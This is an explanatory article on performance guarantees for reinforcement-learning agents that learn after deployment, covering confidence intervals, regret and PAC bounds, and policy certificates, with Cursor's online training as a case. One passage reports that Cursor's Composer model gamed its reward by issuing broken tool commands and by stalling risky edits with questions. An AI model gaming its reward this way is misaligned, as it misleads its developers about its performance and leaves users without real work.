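# Performance guarantees for AI agents that keep learning after deployment

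## Agents that learn while in use, and how their performance is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Developers usually finish this process before they release a system. If the agent keeps learning during use, its performance can fall as well as rise, because it has to try things whose results it does not yet know. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes sharp drops in performance during learning as common, for example when the agent starts to explore an unfamiliar part of its environment.

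A test before release measures how the agent behaved on the day of the test. An update changes that behaviour, so the old result may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. A performance guarantee for a learning agent is meant to address this problem. It is a mathematical statement about how well the agent will do, true with a stated probability under stated assumptions about the environment. Regret bounds limit the agent's total loss over a whole run, PAC bounds limit the number of bad episodes, and policy certificates limit how bad the next episode can be.

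### States, policies and returns

At each time step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the example of a medical setting, where the state might be a patient's vital signs and the action a choice of treatment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task. It lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then the environment resets, so a bad outcome in one episode does not carry over to the next. The policy may also depend on the time step, because an action that makes sense at the start of an episode may be pointless at the end.

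The return of a policy π, written ρ(π), is the expected sum of its rewards over one episode. Environments contain chance, so the same policy collects different sums in different episodes, and the return is the average over this randomness. A policy with a return of 4 can still collect 1 in some episodes. The agent and its operator see only the sums from individual episodes, which are noisy estimates of the return.

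Whether a return is good depends on what was possible. The optimality gap of the policy used in episode k is the best achievable return minus the return of that policy:

Δ_k = ρ* − ρ(π_k)

Nobody observes the gap between an agent's return and the best policy's return directly, because both are unknown. An operator may estimate fairly well that the agent's return is about 3.5 without knowing whether the best policy's would be 3.6 or 4.9.

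Exploration means choosing actions in order to learn what they lead to, while exploitation means repeating actions that have already worked. An agent that only exploits will settle on the first tolerable policy it finds, even if a better one exists. Exploring can lead it to the better policy, but some episodes will go worse than they needed to along the way. A dip in performance can therefore be part of learning that is going well. Users who meet the agent during the dip still get worse results, and averages taken over a long run hide this. Steier gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

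The last term is the failure probability, δ. Any statement derived from a finite amount of data can be false because the data happened to be unrepresentative. A guarantee at level δ holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If one gathered new data and recomputed the bound many times, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would produce a false statement, which is one in twenty at δ = 0.05.

### An interval for a policy that stays the same

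A hypothetical triage assistant in a clinic sorts the information it has about a patient into one of ten states (S = 10). In each state, it can take one of four actions (A = 4): ask a further question, order a test, raise the patient's priority or lower it. It makes five decisions per patient (H = 5), and a nurse later grades each decision between 0 and 1. Each patient is one episode, so returns lie between 0 and 5.

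This problem is tiny by the standards of real systems, but it has about 10³⁰ possible policies. A policy fixes one of four actions for each of ten states at each of five steps, which gives 4⁵⁰ combinations. The clinic cannot try them all beforehand.

It can test one. Suppose the clinic freezes the assistant, so that its policy does not change, and lets it handle 1,000 patients. The average of the 1,000 observed sums comes to 3.5. How far can the true return be from that? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives an answer that requires no knowledge of how the sums vary. If n independent observations all lie between 0 and b, the probability that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most

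2 · exp(−2nt²/b²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of an interval around the average:

t = b · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For the clinic, b = 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.043, and multiplying by b gives a t of about 0.21. The clinic can state, with a failure probability of at most 5%, that the assistant's return lies between 3.29 and 3.71. It would need four times as many patients to halve the width of this interval.

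People like the calculation because it requires few assumptions. The patients must be independent of one another and come from the same population as the clinic's later patients, and each sum must lie between 0 and 5. The clinic must also have chosen the policy before it saw the 1,000 patients, a condition that is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the set-up.

### What goes wrong when the policy comes from the data

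Suppose the assistant now learns while in use and updates its policy after the thousandth patient. The new policy tries an unfamiliar action early in the conversation and has a return of 2.8. The interval from 3.29 to 3.71 is still correct for the old policy, but the clinic no longer uses that policy.

Dann and colleagues point out that existing methods for judging one policy by data from another estimate the return of a fixed policy, and offer little or no guarantee when the agent computed the policy from that same data. Reusing the 1,000 episodes to estimate what the new policy will earn would therefore come with little or no guarantee, even though they contain information about all four actions.

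The size of the error is easy to underestimate. Suppose all four actions are equally good. Whatever the assistant does, each decision earns 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, and the next state is equally likely to be any of the ten. Every policy then has a return of exactly 2.5. The clinic collects 1,000 episodes with randomly chosen actions. Each of the 50 combinations of state and step occurs about 100 times, so each action gets about 25 trials in each combination. The average of 25 rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest of the four averages is typically near 0.60, though the true average for every action is 0.5.

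The learner picks the action with the highest average in every combination. It adds up the five averages that go with its choices and gets an estimated return of about 3.0. If the clinic attaches the half-width of 0.21 to this figure, the interval runs from roughly 2.8 to 3.2 and excludes the true value of 2.5. The interval misses almost every time, not just in the rare cases that δ allows for, because the procedure favors actions whose averages are high by chance. The highest of four averages therefore tends to be too high, even though each of the 200 averages is unbiased on its own.

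Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Conformal Selective Acting* that when an operator keeps updating a specialist language model, a test calibrated before an update does not carry over to the rounds after it.

The clinic can get a valid interval for the new policy by freezing it and testing it on another 1,000 patients, but the assistant can't learn from them until the test ends. More frequent updates require shorter tests, and the intervals widen quickly. With 50 patients per version, the half-width is 0.96. With an update after every patient, it is 6.8, which is more than the entire range of possible returns. The test also exposes patients to the new policy before the clinic knows how good it is.

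The other approach is to simultaneously bound the errors of all the estimates the learner might choose from, so that the guarantee holds whichever it chooses. In the example, these are 200 averages of 25 trials each. Dividing δ by 200 and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each average gives a half-width of about 0.42 per decision, and so up to 2.1 over five decisions. The resulting interval, 3.0 plus or minus 2.1, contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use, and it would be wider still if the movement from state to state also had to be estimated. Much of the theory of learning agents aims for guarantees of this kind with much tighter bounds.

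### Which deployed systems learn from live use

Most developers of language models avoid the difficulty by not letting a deployed model learn. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed until the next release. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change. Anthropic also says in its developer documentation that its newer model names, which carry no date, do not point to whatever version is latest. Developers can also train new models often without letting deployed ones learn. GitHub, the code-hosting company, trains dozens of candidate models a month for the feature of its Copilot assistant that suggests a programmer's next edit, and tests every new model offline, in internal use and in a controlled comparison among users.

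Besides cost, there is another reason for this caution. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, reviews by people who tried to make the model misbehave, and external approvals all apply to one specific set of weights and don't cover the model once its weights change.

The clearest exception comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain how Cursor trains the model on what users accept and reject. They call this approach unusual because most other providers bring out a new model only as a named release every few months. In the terms defined above, the state is the user's code, the action is a suggestion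 or the decision to show nothing, and each episode is one step long. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A policy that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%.

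The learning method, policy gradient, lets the model act somewhat at random and then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. It needs data from the policy it is improving, but after each update the company has data only from the previous one. So Cursor has to release every new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users before it can take the next step, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. The triage clinic's problem with stale records therefore affects training as well as testing. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Those figures compare the end of the process with its beginning and don't show how the versions in between performed, although users worked with those too.

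In March 2026 Cursor described the same practice for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns billions of tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. They acknowledge that an updated version may be worse than the last one in unexpected ways, so Cursor runs each one through its evaluation suites before deployment to check for significant regressions.

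That check is sensible but limited. According to the same post, simulated environments fail to capture the person using the tool, and a fixed suite of tests presumably shares some of that weakness. Frequent releases also give the checks more chances to be wrong. If each check had a 0.05 probability of giving a false result, and Cursor shipped a version every five hours, a false result could occur about once every four days. The post also reports a live comparison for Composer 1.5, in which the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. It gives no sample sizes or error ranges. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the product page for a later version, repeats the general description without making clear whether that version learns this way.

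Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply had monitoring not caught this, and they changed the reward in response. Return and optimality gap are both sums of the reward as the developer wrote it, so when Composer issued broken commands to avoid a penalty, the return Cursor measured could rise without any benefit to users.

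An agent's policy can change even when its model's weights are frozen. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, confirm that agents run on models whose weights developers update rarely, if at all, after deployment. They make such agents learn by giving them an external memory, in which the agent stores a short written lesson after each episode. Their employer makes one such memory. On 97 simulated banking-service tasks, each attempted four times, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when also given the correct solution after a failure. With success-or-failure feedback alone, the agent repeated a success on the next attempt at a rate of 0.88, so it failed about one in eight of the tasks it had just solved. Some of these failures are surely due to ordinary variation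 between runs, which also affects an agent without memory.

For the purposes of a guarantee, the policy is everything that determines the agent's choice in a given state, including the contents of its memory. An operator who keeps the same model version but lets the memory grow is running a new policy each time the agent stores a lesson.

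## Regret and PAC bounds over the whole run

An agent that stores a lesson after every episode never keeps one policy long enough for the clinic's 1,000-patient test. One can still limit how much such an agent loses in total. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the sum of the optimality gaps over the first T episodes:

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

Regret compares expected returns rather than observed rewards, so a patient's bad luck under the best policy adds nothing to it. If an agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to T. If its regret grows more slowly, the average gap R(T)/T shrinks towards zero. The typical result is regret of order √T, so a run 100 times as long has 10 times the total regret and a tenth of the average.

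### A clinic with one kind of patient

The √T is easiest to derive when there is only one state and one decision per episode. Suppose every patient looks the same to the triage assistant, and it picks one of its four actions for each. Researchers call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with different payoffs. The assistant sees only the reward of the action it took.

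An agent that always takes the action with the best average reward so far can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two actions. One always earns 0.5, and the other earns 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each of them once. With probability 1/4, the better action earns 0 on its first trial, and the agent never takes it again. The agent then loses an average of 0.25 per round compared with taking the better action.

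The agent can reduce this risk by trying every action a fixed number of times before it settles on one. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), regret then grows as T^(2/3) if the number of trials is well chosen. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for √T. The fixed schedule wastes trials on actions that the data have already ruled out.

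To do better, the agent needs an interval for each action that is valid in every round. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because the number of times the agent has tried an action depends on the rewards it got. It might, for instance, try an action twice and then a third time only if both rewards were 0. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* solves this with a thought experiment in which each action has a tape of rewards drawn in advance. The agent's n-th use of an action reveals the n-th entry on that action's tape. The entries are independent, whatever the agent does.

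With A actions and T rounds, there are at most AT averages that the agent could ever see: for each action, the average of the first n entries, with n from 1 to T. Dividing δ equally among them, as with the clinic's 200 averages, gives a half-width of

r(n) = √( ln(2AT/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all AT intervals are valid at once, whichever actions the agent chooses. Their width grows slowly with AT, which appears only inside a logarithm. For four actions, 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.27 after 100 trials of an action and 0.05 after 2,500.

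### The optimistic choice

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end. This rule is an example of optimism, in which the agent acts as if every uncertain quantity had its most favourable plausible value. Suppose the assistant has ordered a test for 400 patients, with an average reward of 0.55, and asked a further question of 100 patients, with an average of 0.45. The upper ends of the intervals are 0.68 and 0.72, so the assistant asks the next patient a further question, even though that action has the lower average. If the action is bad, more trials will narrow its interval and bring the upper end down.

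The agent's loss in any round is at most the full width of the interval for the action it picks. To see this, write μ(a) for the true average reward of action a, a* for the best action, and U(a) for the upper end of the interval for a. If all the intervals are valid and the agent picks a, then

μ(a*) ≤ U(a*) ≤ U(a) ≤ μ(a) + 2r(n)

The first inequality holds because the interval for a* contains μ(a*). The second holds because the agent picked the action with the highest upper end. The third holds because the observed average for a is at most r(n) above μ(a), and the upper end adds another r(n). The gap μ(a*) − μ(a) is therefore at most 2r(n). In the example, the true average for asking the further question is at most 0.53 below that of the best action.

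The remaining step is to add up the widths. An action that the agent uses m times costs at most 1 on its first use and then at most 2r(1), 2r(2) and so on, up to 2r(m−1). These terms shrink as 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m is less than 2√m. The uses of all A actions add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when the agent uses every action equally often, in which case it is √(AT). Putting this together gives

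R(T) ≤ A + √( 8 · A · T · ln(2AT/δ) )

For the one-state clinic, the bound is about 2,100 after 10,000 patients, or 0.21 per patient, and about 24,600 after a million, or 0.025 per patient. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) finds that the same regret proof works for most optimistic bandit algorithms. The proof relies on a confidence radius that shrinks as trials accumulate.

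Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AT) on some bandit problem. If the true average rewards of two actions differ by about 1/√T, T rounds are too few to tell reliably which action is better. An agent that settles on the wrong one loses about 1/√T per round, or about √T over all T rounds.

Many problems are easier than this worst case because the bad actions are clearly bad. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) analyses UCB1, a standard version of the algorithm. After about 6 ln T/Δ² uses of an action with gap Δ, UCB1 picks it again only if an interval has failed. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 8,300 uses and a total loss of about 830 for each such action.

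### From one decision to a whole episode

When an episode has several steps, an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. An agent may have to pass through unremarkable states to reach one it knows little about. Random exploration is bad at reaching such states. If only one sequence of actions leads to a valuable state, an agent that chooses among four actions at random finds it about once in 1,000 episodes when each episode has H = 5 steps, and about once in a trillion when H = 20.

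*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) extends optimism to such tasks with an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode, UCBVI works backwards from the last step, computing a deliberately high estimate of the rewards still to come for every state and action. This optimistic value is the sum of the immediate reward, the average optimistic value of the states that followed in past data, and a bonus that shrinks as the number of past trials grows. A state-action pair that the agent has never tried gets the highest possible value, H. Because the calculation runs backwards, a high value for an unfamiliar state also raises the value of the actions that lead there.

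The proof then follows the bandit argument. With high probability, the optimistic value at the start of the episode is at least the best achievable return, so the optimality gap is at most the optimistic value minus the policy's actual return. This difference comes from the bonuses and estimation errors for the state-action pairs that the policy is likely to visit. Each visit to a pair shrinks its bonus and estimation error, and there are only S × A pairs.

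How fast the bound grows with H depends on the bonus. A simple bonus assumes only that the value of the next state lies between 0 and H, and it gives regret of order √(SAH³T) over T episodes. A better bonus uses the variance of the next state's value, estimated from the data. This variance can be as high as H² at any one step, but its sum over an episode is also at most H², because it cannot exceed the variance of the total reward. The regret therefore falls to order √(SAH²T) once T is large.

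### Counting the bad episodes

Regret adds up large and small losses, while a PAC bound limits the number of episodes with a loss above a chosen size ε. Let N_ε be the number of episodes, over an unlimited run, in which the gap exceeds ε. An algorithm satisfies a PAC bound for ε if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a stated limit that grows at most polynomially with S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

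Researchers also use PAC for a different guarantee, in which the algorithm stops after some number of episodes and outputs a policy whose gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define both guarantees and call this one best-policy identification. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the step.) Steier uses PAC mainly in this sense. Best-policy identification suits a clinic that runs a trial, freezes the resulting policy and then deploys it. It does not limit how badly patients fare during the trial, so the bound on N_ε is more relevant to an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

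Low regret does not imply few bad episodes, as Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. Suppose a bound allows regret of √T, and some bad policy has a gap of 1. An algorithm could use the best policy in every episode except numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it uses the bad one. After T episodes it has made at most √T mistakes, so it satisfies the bound. The mistakes become rarer but never stop, so N_ε is infinite for every ε below 1. As Dann and colleagues point out, a hospital could have an optimal regret bound and still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

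A PAC bound has the opposite weakness. It does not count gaps of ε or less, so an algorithm can settle on a policy with a gap of exactly ε and keep it forever. Its regret then grows in proportion to T, reaching 100,000 over a million episodes when ε = 0.1. Many algorithms designed for PAC bounds do behave like this, because they stop learning once they find a good enough policy. An operator who knows T in advance can choose ε accordingly. If the PAC bound is C/ε², the total loss is at most about CH/ε² + εT, and the best choice of ε makes this of order T^(2/3), which is no better than exploring on a fixed schedule in a bandit.

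Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret (the average over all possible runs) that grows more slowly than T on every two-action bandit. To meet the PAC bound, the agent must eventually stop choosing an action that looks slightly worse. In a few runs, that action is the best one but its early rewards were misleading, so the agent loses the same amount in every later round.

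The bounds derived above avoid the conflict because they hold with probability 1 − δ and don't limit regret in the remaining runs. Expected regret includes those runs, so it can be much larger. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) describes a version of UCB whose total regret, with probability 1 − δ, stays below a constant however long the run. Its expected regret may still grow as δT, which would be 50,000 after a million rounds at δ = 0.05.

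### One bound for every accuracy

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit on N_ε must hold for every ε above zero at once. This rules out both algorithms above. The one that errs in episodes 1, 4, 9 and 16 makes infinitely many mistakes of size 1, and the one whose gap settles at 0.1 makes infinitely many mistakes larger than 0.05. A Uniform-PAC algorithm's gap converges to zero with the same probability.

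A Uniform-PAC bound implies both an ordinary PAC bound for any chosen ε and a regret bound. If we plot the gaps of the first T episodes from largest to smallest, the regret is the area under the curve. A Uniform-PAC bound limits this area because it limits the curve's width at every height ε, whereas a PAC bound for a single ε limits the width only at that height.

Suppose that for every ε at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε. At the height ε₀ = √(C/T), this limit equals T, so below that height it adds nothing to the fact that there are only T episodes. The area below ε₀ is at most T × ε₀ = √(CT). The area above ε₀ is at most the integral of C/ε² from ε₀ upwards, which is C/ε₀ and also equals √(CT). Hence

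R(T) ≤ 2 · √(CT)

UCBVI does not satisfy a Uniform-PAC bound. Its confidence intervals have a width of about √(ln T/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. If the agent stops trying a bad action, n stays the same while ln T keeps growing, so the interval slowly widens. Eventually its upper end is again the highest among the actions in that state, and the agent tries the bad action again. This cycle repeats, so the agent tries the bad action infinitely often.

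Dann and colleagues therefore built an algorithm called UBEV, whose intervals depend on n alone. In the triage clinic, with δ = 0.05, the half-width for an average reward would be

√( (2 ln ln n + 11.2) / n )

for n of 3 or more, which is 0.38 after 100 trials and 0.04 after 10,000. The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its mean over an unlimited number of observations. An interval that shrank any faster would eventually fail. Since the width does not change while the agent leaves an action alone, passing time by itself gives the agent no reason to return to it. The agent can still return if the alternatives turn out worse than they looked. In a simulated task with 10 steps and 3 actions, UBEV also learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed from it essentially only in the widths of its intervals.

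### Why some papers quote H² and others H³

A lower bound shows how badly every algorithm must do on at least some problem. When an algorithm's guarantee matches the lower bound, researchers call its rate minimax, meaning the best achievable in the worst-case environment. Published rates for episodic tasks with S states and A actions seem to differ in the power of H. Steier gives SAH³/ε² episodes as the minimax PAC rate, while a post by Stanford AI Lab gives SAH² as the optimal dependence.

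Both can be right, because the answer depends on whether the environment's dynamics may differ between steps. If asking a further question in the clinic has the same effect at the first decision as at the fifth, the assistant can pool its data from all five steps. If patients tire and answer the fifth question differently, the assistant can't use data from the first step to learn about the fifth, and it has H times as much to learn.

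Darwiche Domingues and colleagues make this precise with a family of environments designed to be hard. The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then travels to one of many final states and takes one action there. With probability one half, that action leads to a state that gives rewards for the rest of the episode; otherwise it leads to one that gives none. A single combination of time, final state and action improves these odds slightly. The agent must find it among roughly H × S × A combinations, so the problem is a bandit with HSA actions and rewards of up to about H. A bandit with that many actions has regret of order √(HSAT), and multiplying by H for the larger rewards gives √(SAH³T). If the dynamics are the same at every step, there are only about SA combinations, which gives √(SAH²T).

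The last two rows apply these rates to the triage clinic. All figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| | Same dynamics at every step | Dynamics may differ between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over T episodes | √(SAH²T) | √(SAH³T) |
| Episodes with a gap above ε | SAH²/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| Clinic: regret over a million episodes | 31,600 | 70,700 |
| Clinic: episodes with a gap above 0.1 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

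T can also cause confusion because it sometimes counts steps instead of episodes. Azar and colleagues state their result as √(SAHT) with T in steps, which is the same as √(SAH²T) with T in episodes. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), UCBVI with variance-based bonuses also matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, when the dynamics depend on the step. All these rates apply to environments whose states fit in a table and which reset after each episode. Richer models and tasks without resets need different analyses.

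### A million patients

Suppose the dynamics in the clinic are the same at every step. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, regret of √(SAH²T) comes to about 31,600 after a million patients, an average of 0.03 per patient on a scale from 0 to 5. The same total allows about 6,300 complete failures at any point in the run, each with a return of 0 when the best policy would have earned 5, if the assistant performs perfectly in every other episode.

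A Uniform-PAC bound at the optimal rate would allow far fewer severe failures. The term SAH²/ε² allows about 60 episodes with a gap above 4, while regret of 31,600 allows 7,900. The bound that Dann and colleagues prove for UBEV is looser. It has two more factors of H and, for large gaps, another factor of S, so it would allow about 15,600 such episodes.

The constants and logarithms missing from these figures are not small. The regret bound that Azar and colleagues prove for the better version of UCBVI is, with L standing for a logarithm,

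30·H·L·√(SAT) + 2,500·H²S²A·L² + 4·H^(3/2)·√(TL)

For the clinic at δ = 0.05, L is about 25, the first term is 24 million, and the second is 16 billion. Regret over a million patients with gaps of at most 5 cannot exceed 5 million anyway, so the theorem adds nothing at this scale. It would improve on the trivial limit of 5 per patient only after more than six billion patients. The algorithm probably does far better, since such proofs use generous constants to keep the algebra manageable, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

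Dann and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared algorithms in simulation. Three of the older methods wait for a prescribed amount of data before they change their policy. With the waiting periods their proofs require, none would have updated its policy in 10 million episodes in a five-state environment. The researchers shortened the waiting periods by a factor of a thousand for two methods and a million for the third, which made the methods work but meant their guarantees no longer applied.

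### Which episodes are the bad ones

Even with perfect constants, the clinic could not use a bound on the whole run to predict which patients the assistant will treat badly. Stanford AI Lab calls this a lack of accountability, because PAC and regret bounds limit how often an algorithm performs badly but cannot be used to identify when. The clinic also cannot count failures as they happen, because it never observes the gaps. After a bad week, it does not know how many of the 6,300 possible failures have already occurred.

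A good record doesn't tighten the bound on future losses either. For two million patients, √(SAH²T) is about 44,700. If the assistant lost almost nothing on the first million patients, it could lose nearly all of the 44,700 on the second million and still satisfy the bound. Subtracting the first million's bound of 31,600 does not limit the later loss to 13,100, because 31,600 is only an upper limit on the earlier loss.

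A nurse deciding whether the assistant should see the next patient needs a limit on the gap in that episode before the episode starts. Policy certificates provide this limit, and an IPOC bound, like the one proved for the algorithm ORLC, also restricts how often the limit can be large.

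## Certificates on the return of the next episode

Suppose the clinic learns, before the triage assistant sees a patient, that the assistant's return under its current policy is between 3.1 and 4.0 and that no policy could have a return above 4.0. The interval is a return certificate. The current policy's return is therefore at most 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9 below the best possible, and this limit on the optimality gap is an optimality certificate. Dann and colleagues introduced both kinds of certificate in *Policy Certificates*, along with two algorithms that compute them while learning.

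### What an IPOC bound requires

An algorithm with an IPOC bound outputs three things before each episode k: the policy π_k it is about to run, an interval I_k, and a number ε_k at least as large as the width of that interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate must be valid:

ρ(π_k) ∈ I_k and Δ_k ≤ ε_k, for all k

An algorithm could produce valid but useless certificates by outputting the interval from 0 to 5 and a gap of at most 5 for every patient. The definition therefore also limits the size of the certificates. In the cumulative version, the sum ε_1 + … + ε_T must stay below a stated function of T. In the mistake version, for every ε, the number of episodes with ε_k above ε must stay below a stated function of ε.

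The failure probability δ applies to the whole run. At δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs contain no false certificate, even over a million patients. In the remaining runs, any number of certificates may be false, and the clinic cannot tell which kind of run it is in.

Since a valid certificate is never smaller than the gap, any upper bound on the certificates also bounds the gaps. A mistake IPOC bound therefore implies a Uniform-PAC bound, and a cumulative IPOC bound implies a regret bound. The certificates also help an operator who has to stop the learning at short notice. If the first 100,000 certificates add up to 60,000, at least one of them is 0.6 or less. When every episode is the same task, the clinic can save the policy with the smallest certificate so far and return to it at any time.

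An older framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), proposed by Li, Littman and Walsh in 2008, also makes a learner declare its uncertainty. For each input, the learner must output either a prediction accurate to within a preset tolerance or "don't know", and the framework limits how often it may output "don't know". Dann and colleagues describe IPOC as in a sense a generalization of KWIK, which only requires the algorithm to declare whether it will do better than a single preset threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic would get the same "don't know" for a possible gap of 0.6 as for one of 4.5. A certificate gives the size of the possible gap, so the clinic can apply one threshold to sprained ankles and a stricter one to chest pain.

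### How ORLC computes a certificate

ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates) handles tasks whose states fit in a table and whose dynamics are the same at every step. Before each episode, it builds an empirical model from all past data. For each state s and action a, the model contains the average observed reward r̂(s,a) and the share of trials P̂(s'|s,a) that led to each next state s'.

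The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, much as UCBVI does. At step h, the upper value of an action is

U_h(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · U_{h+1}(s') + ψ_h(s,a)

where the sum runs over the next states and the margin ψ plays the role of UCBVI's bonus. ORLC caps this value at the highest sum still possible. Its policy takes the action with the highest upper value in each state, and U_h(s) is the upper value of that action.

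ORLC also computes a lower value for the same policy, using the same model and margin:

L_h(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · L_{h+1}(s') − ψ_h(s,a)

This value cannot fall below 0. L_h(s) is the lower value of the action that the policy takes in s, even if another action's lower value is higher. The return certificate is the interval from L_1 to U_1 at the episode's first state, and the optimality certificate is the width of that interval. The same interval gives both certificates because U_1 is at least the best achievable return and L_1 is at most the return of the policy in use.

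Suppose the assistant is making its last decision about a patient in state s. Raising the priority has an average reward of 0.7 with a margin of 0.1, and ordering a test has an average of 0.6 with a margin of 0.3. The assistant orders the test because that action has the higher upper value, 0.9 compared with 0.8. The certificate's interval for this state therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.9, although raising the priority would have guaranteed 0.6. When the assistant explores, the lower end of the certificate drops before the patient is exposed to the unfamiliar action.

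One step earlier, suppose the chosen action has an average reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2. In past cases, the action led to s half the time and otherwise to a state with an interval from 0.5 to 0.7. The upper value is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.6, and the lower value is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8. The certificate for the last two decisions is 0.8 wide on a scale from 0 to 2. Half of that width comes from uncertainty about the last decision and half from the margin at the earlier step.

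### Why the lower end is harder than the upper end

Optimistic algorithms already compute the upper end to choose their actions, so Stanford AI Lab describes it as coming "for free". It is an upper limit on the value of the best policy for the clinic, and neither that policy nor its value depends on the data the assistant collects. In the proof, the next-state values that ORLC averages over n trials therefore count as independent draws of a fixed quantity. Their average differs from the true mean by about H/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

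The lower end concerns the policy in use, which ORLC computed from the same trials, so the lower end is subject to the bias that raised the clinic's estimate from 2.5 to 3.0.

The usual remedy is to bound the error for all possible policies at once. This means multiplying a bound on the total error of the estimated transition probabilities, about √(S/n), by the largest possible value, H. The resulting margin, H√(S/n), is valid however the agent chose its policy, but it is about 3 times too wide for the clinic's ten states and 100 times too wide for ten thousand.

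Dann and colleagues avoid the factor √S in the main term by splitting the problem. They first bound the value of the best policy from below, which is again a fixed target, and then subtract an allowance for how much worse the current policy may be from the next step onwards. That shortfall is unknown, but it is at most U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}, and ORLC has already computed both numbers because it works backwards. The resulting margin is roughly

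H/√n + SH²/n

The number of states now appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster. In the clinic, the second term becomes smaller than the first after about 2,500 trials of an action in a state. The argument works because the current policy comes from a good learner. An arbitrary policy could perform far worse than the best one, which would make the allowance large.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) deals with the dependence on data partly by having the learner hold its policy fixed while it collects a fresh batch of independent episodes. The value function it fits still depends on that batch, so the proof covers all the value functions it might have fitted. The learner therefore needs a whole batch for each policy, whereas ORLC can change its policy after every patient.

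The lower values also improved exploration. The best policy's value is unknown, so a variance-based bonus uses the variance of U instead and adds an allowance for the error. Azar and colleagues derived this allowance for UCBVI through extra steps that added a term of order √(H³T) to their regret bound. ORLC uses U − L as the allowance, which removes the term. This matters when H exceeds SA, which is not the case in the clinic, where H is 5 and SA is 40. In simulations on random tasks with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC still reached the best policy much faster than UCBVI and UBEV at H = 10, and its lead was larger at H = 50.

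### How many wide certificates the theorem allows

With probability at least 1 − δ, ORLC outputs certificates wider than ε in at most about

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

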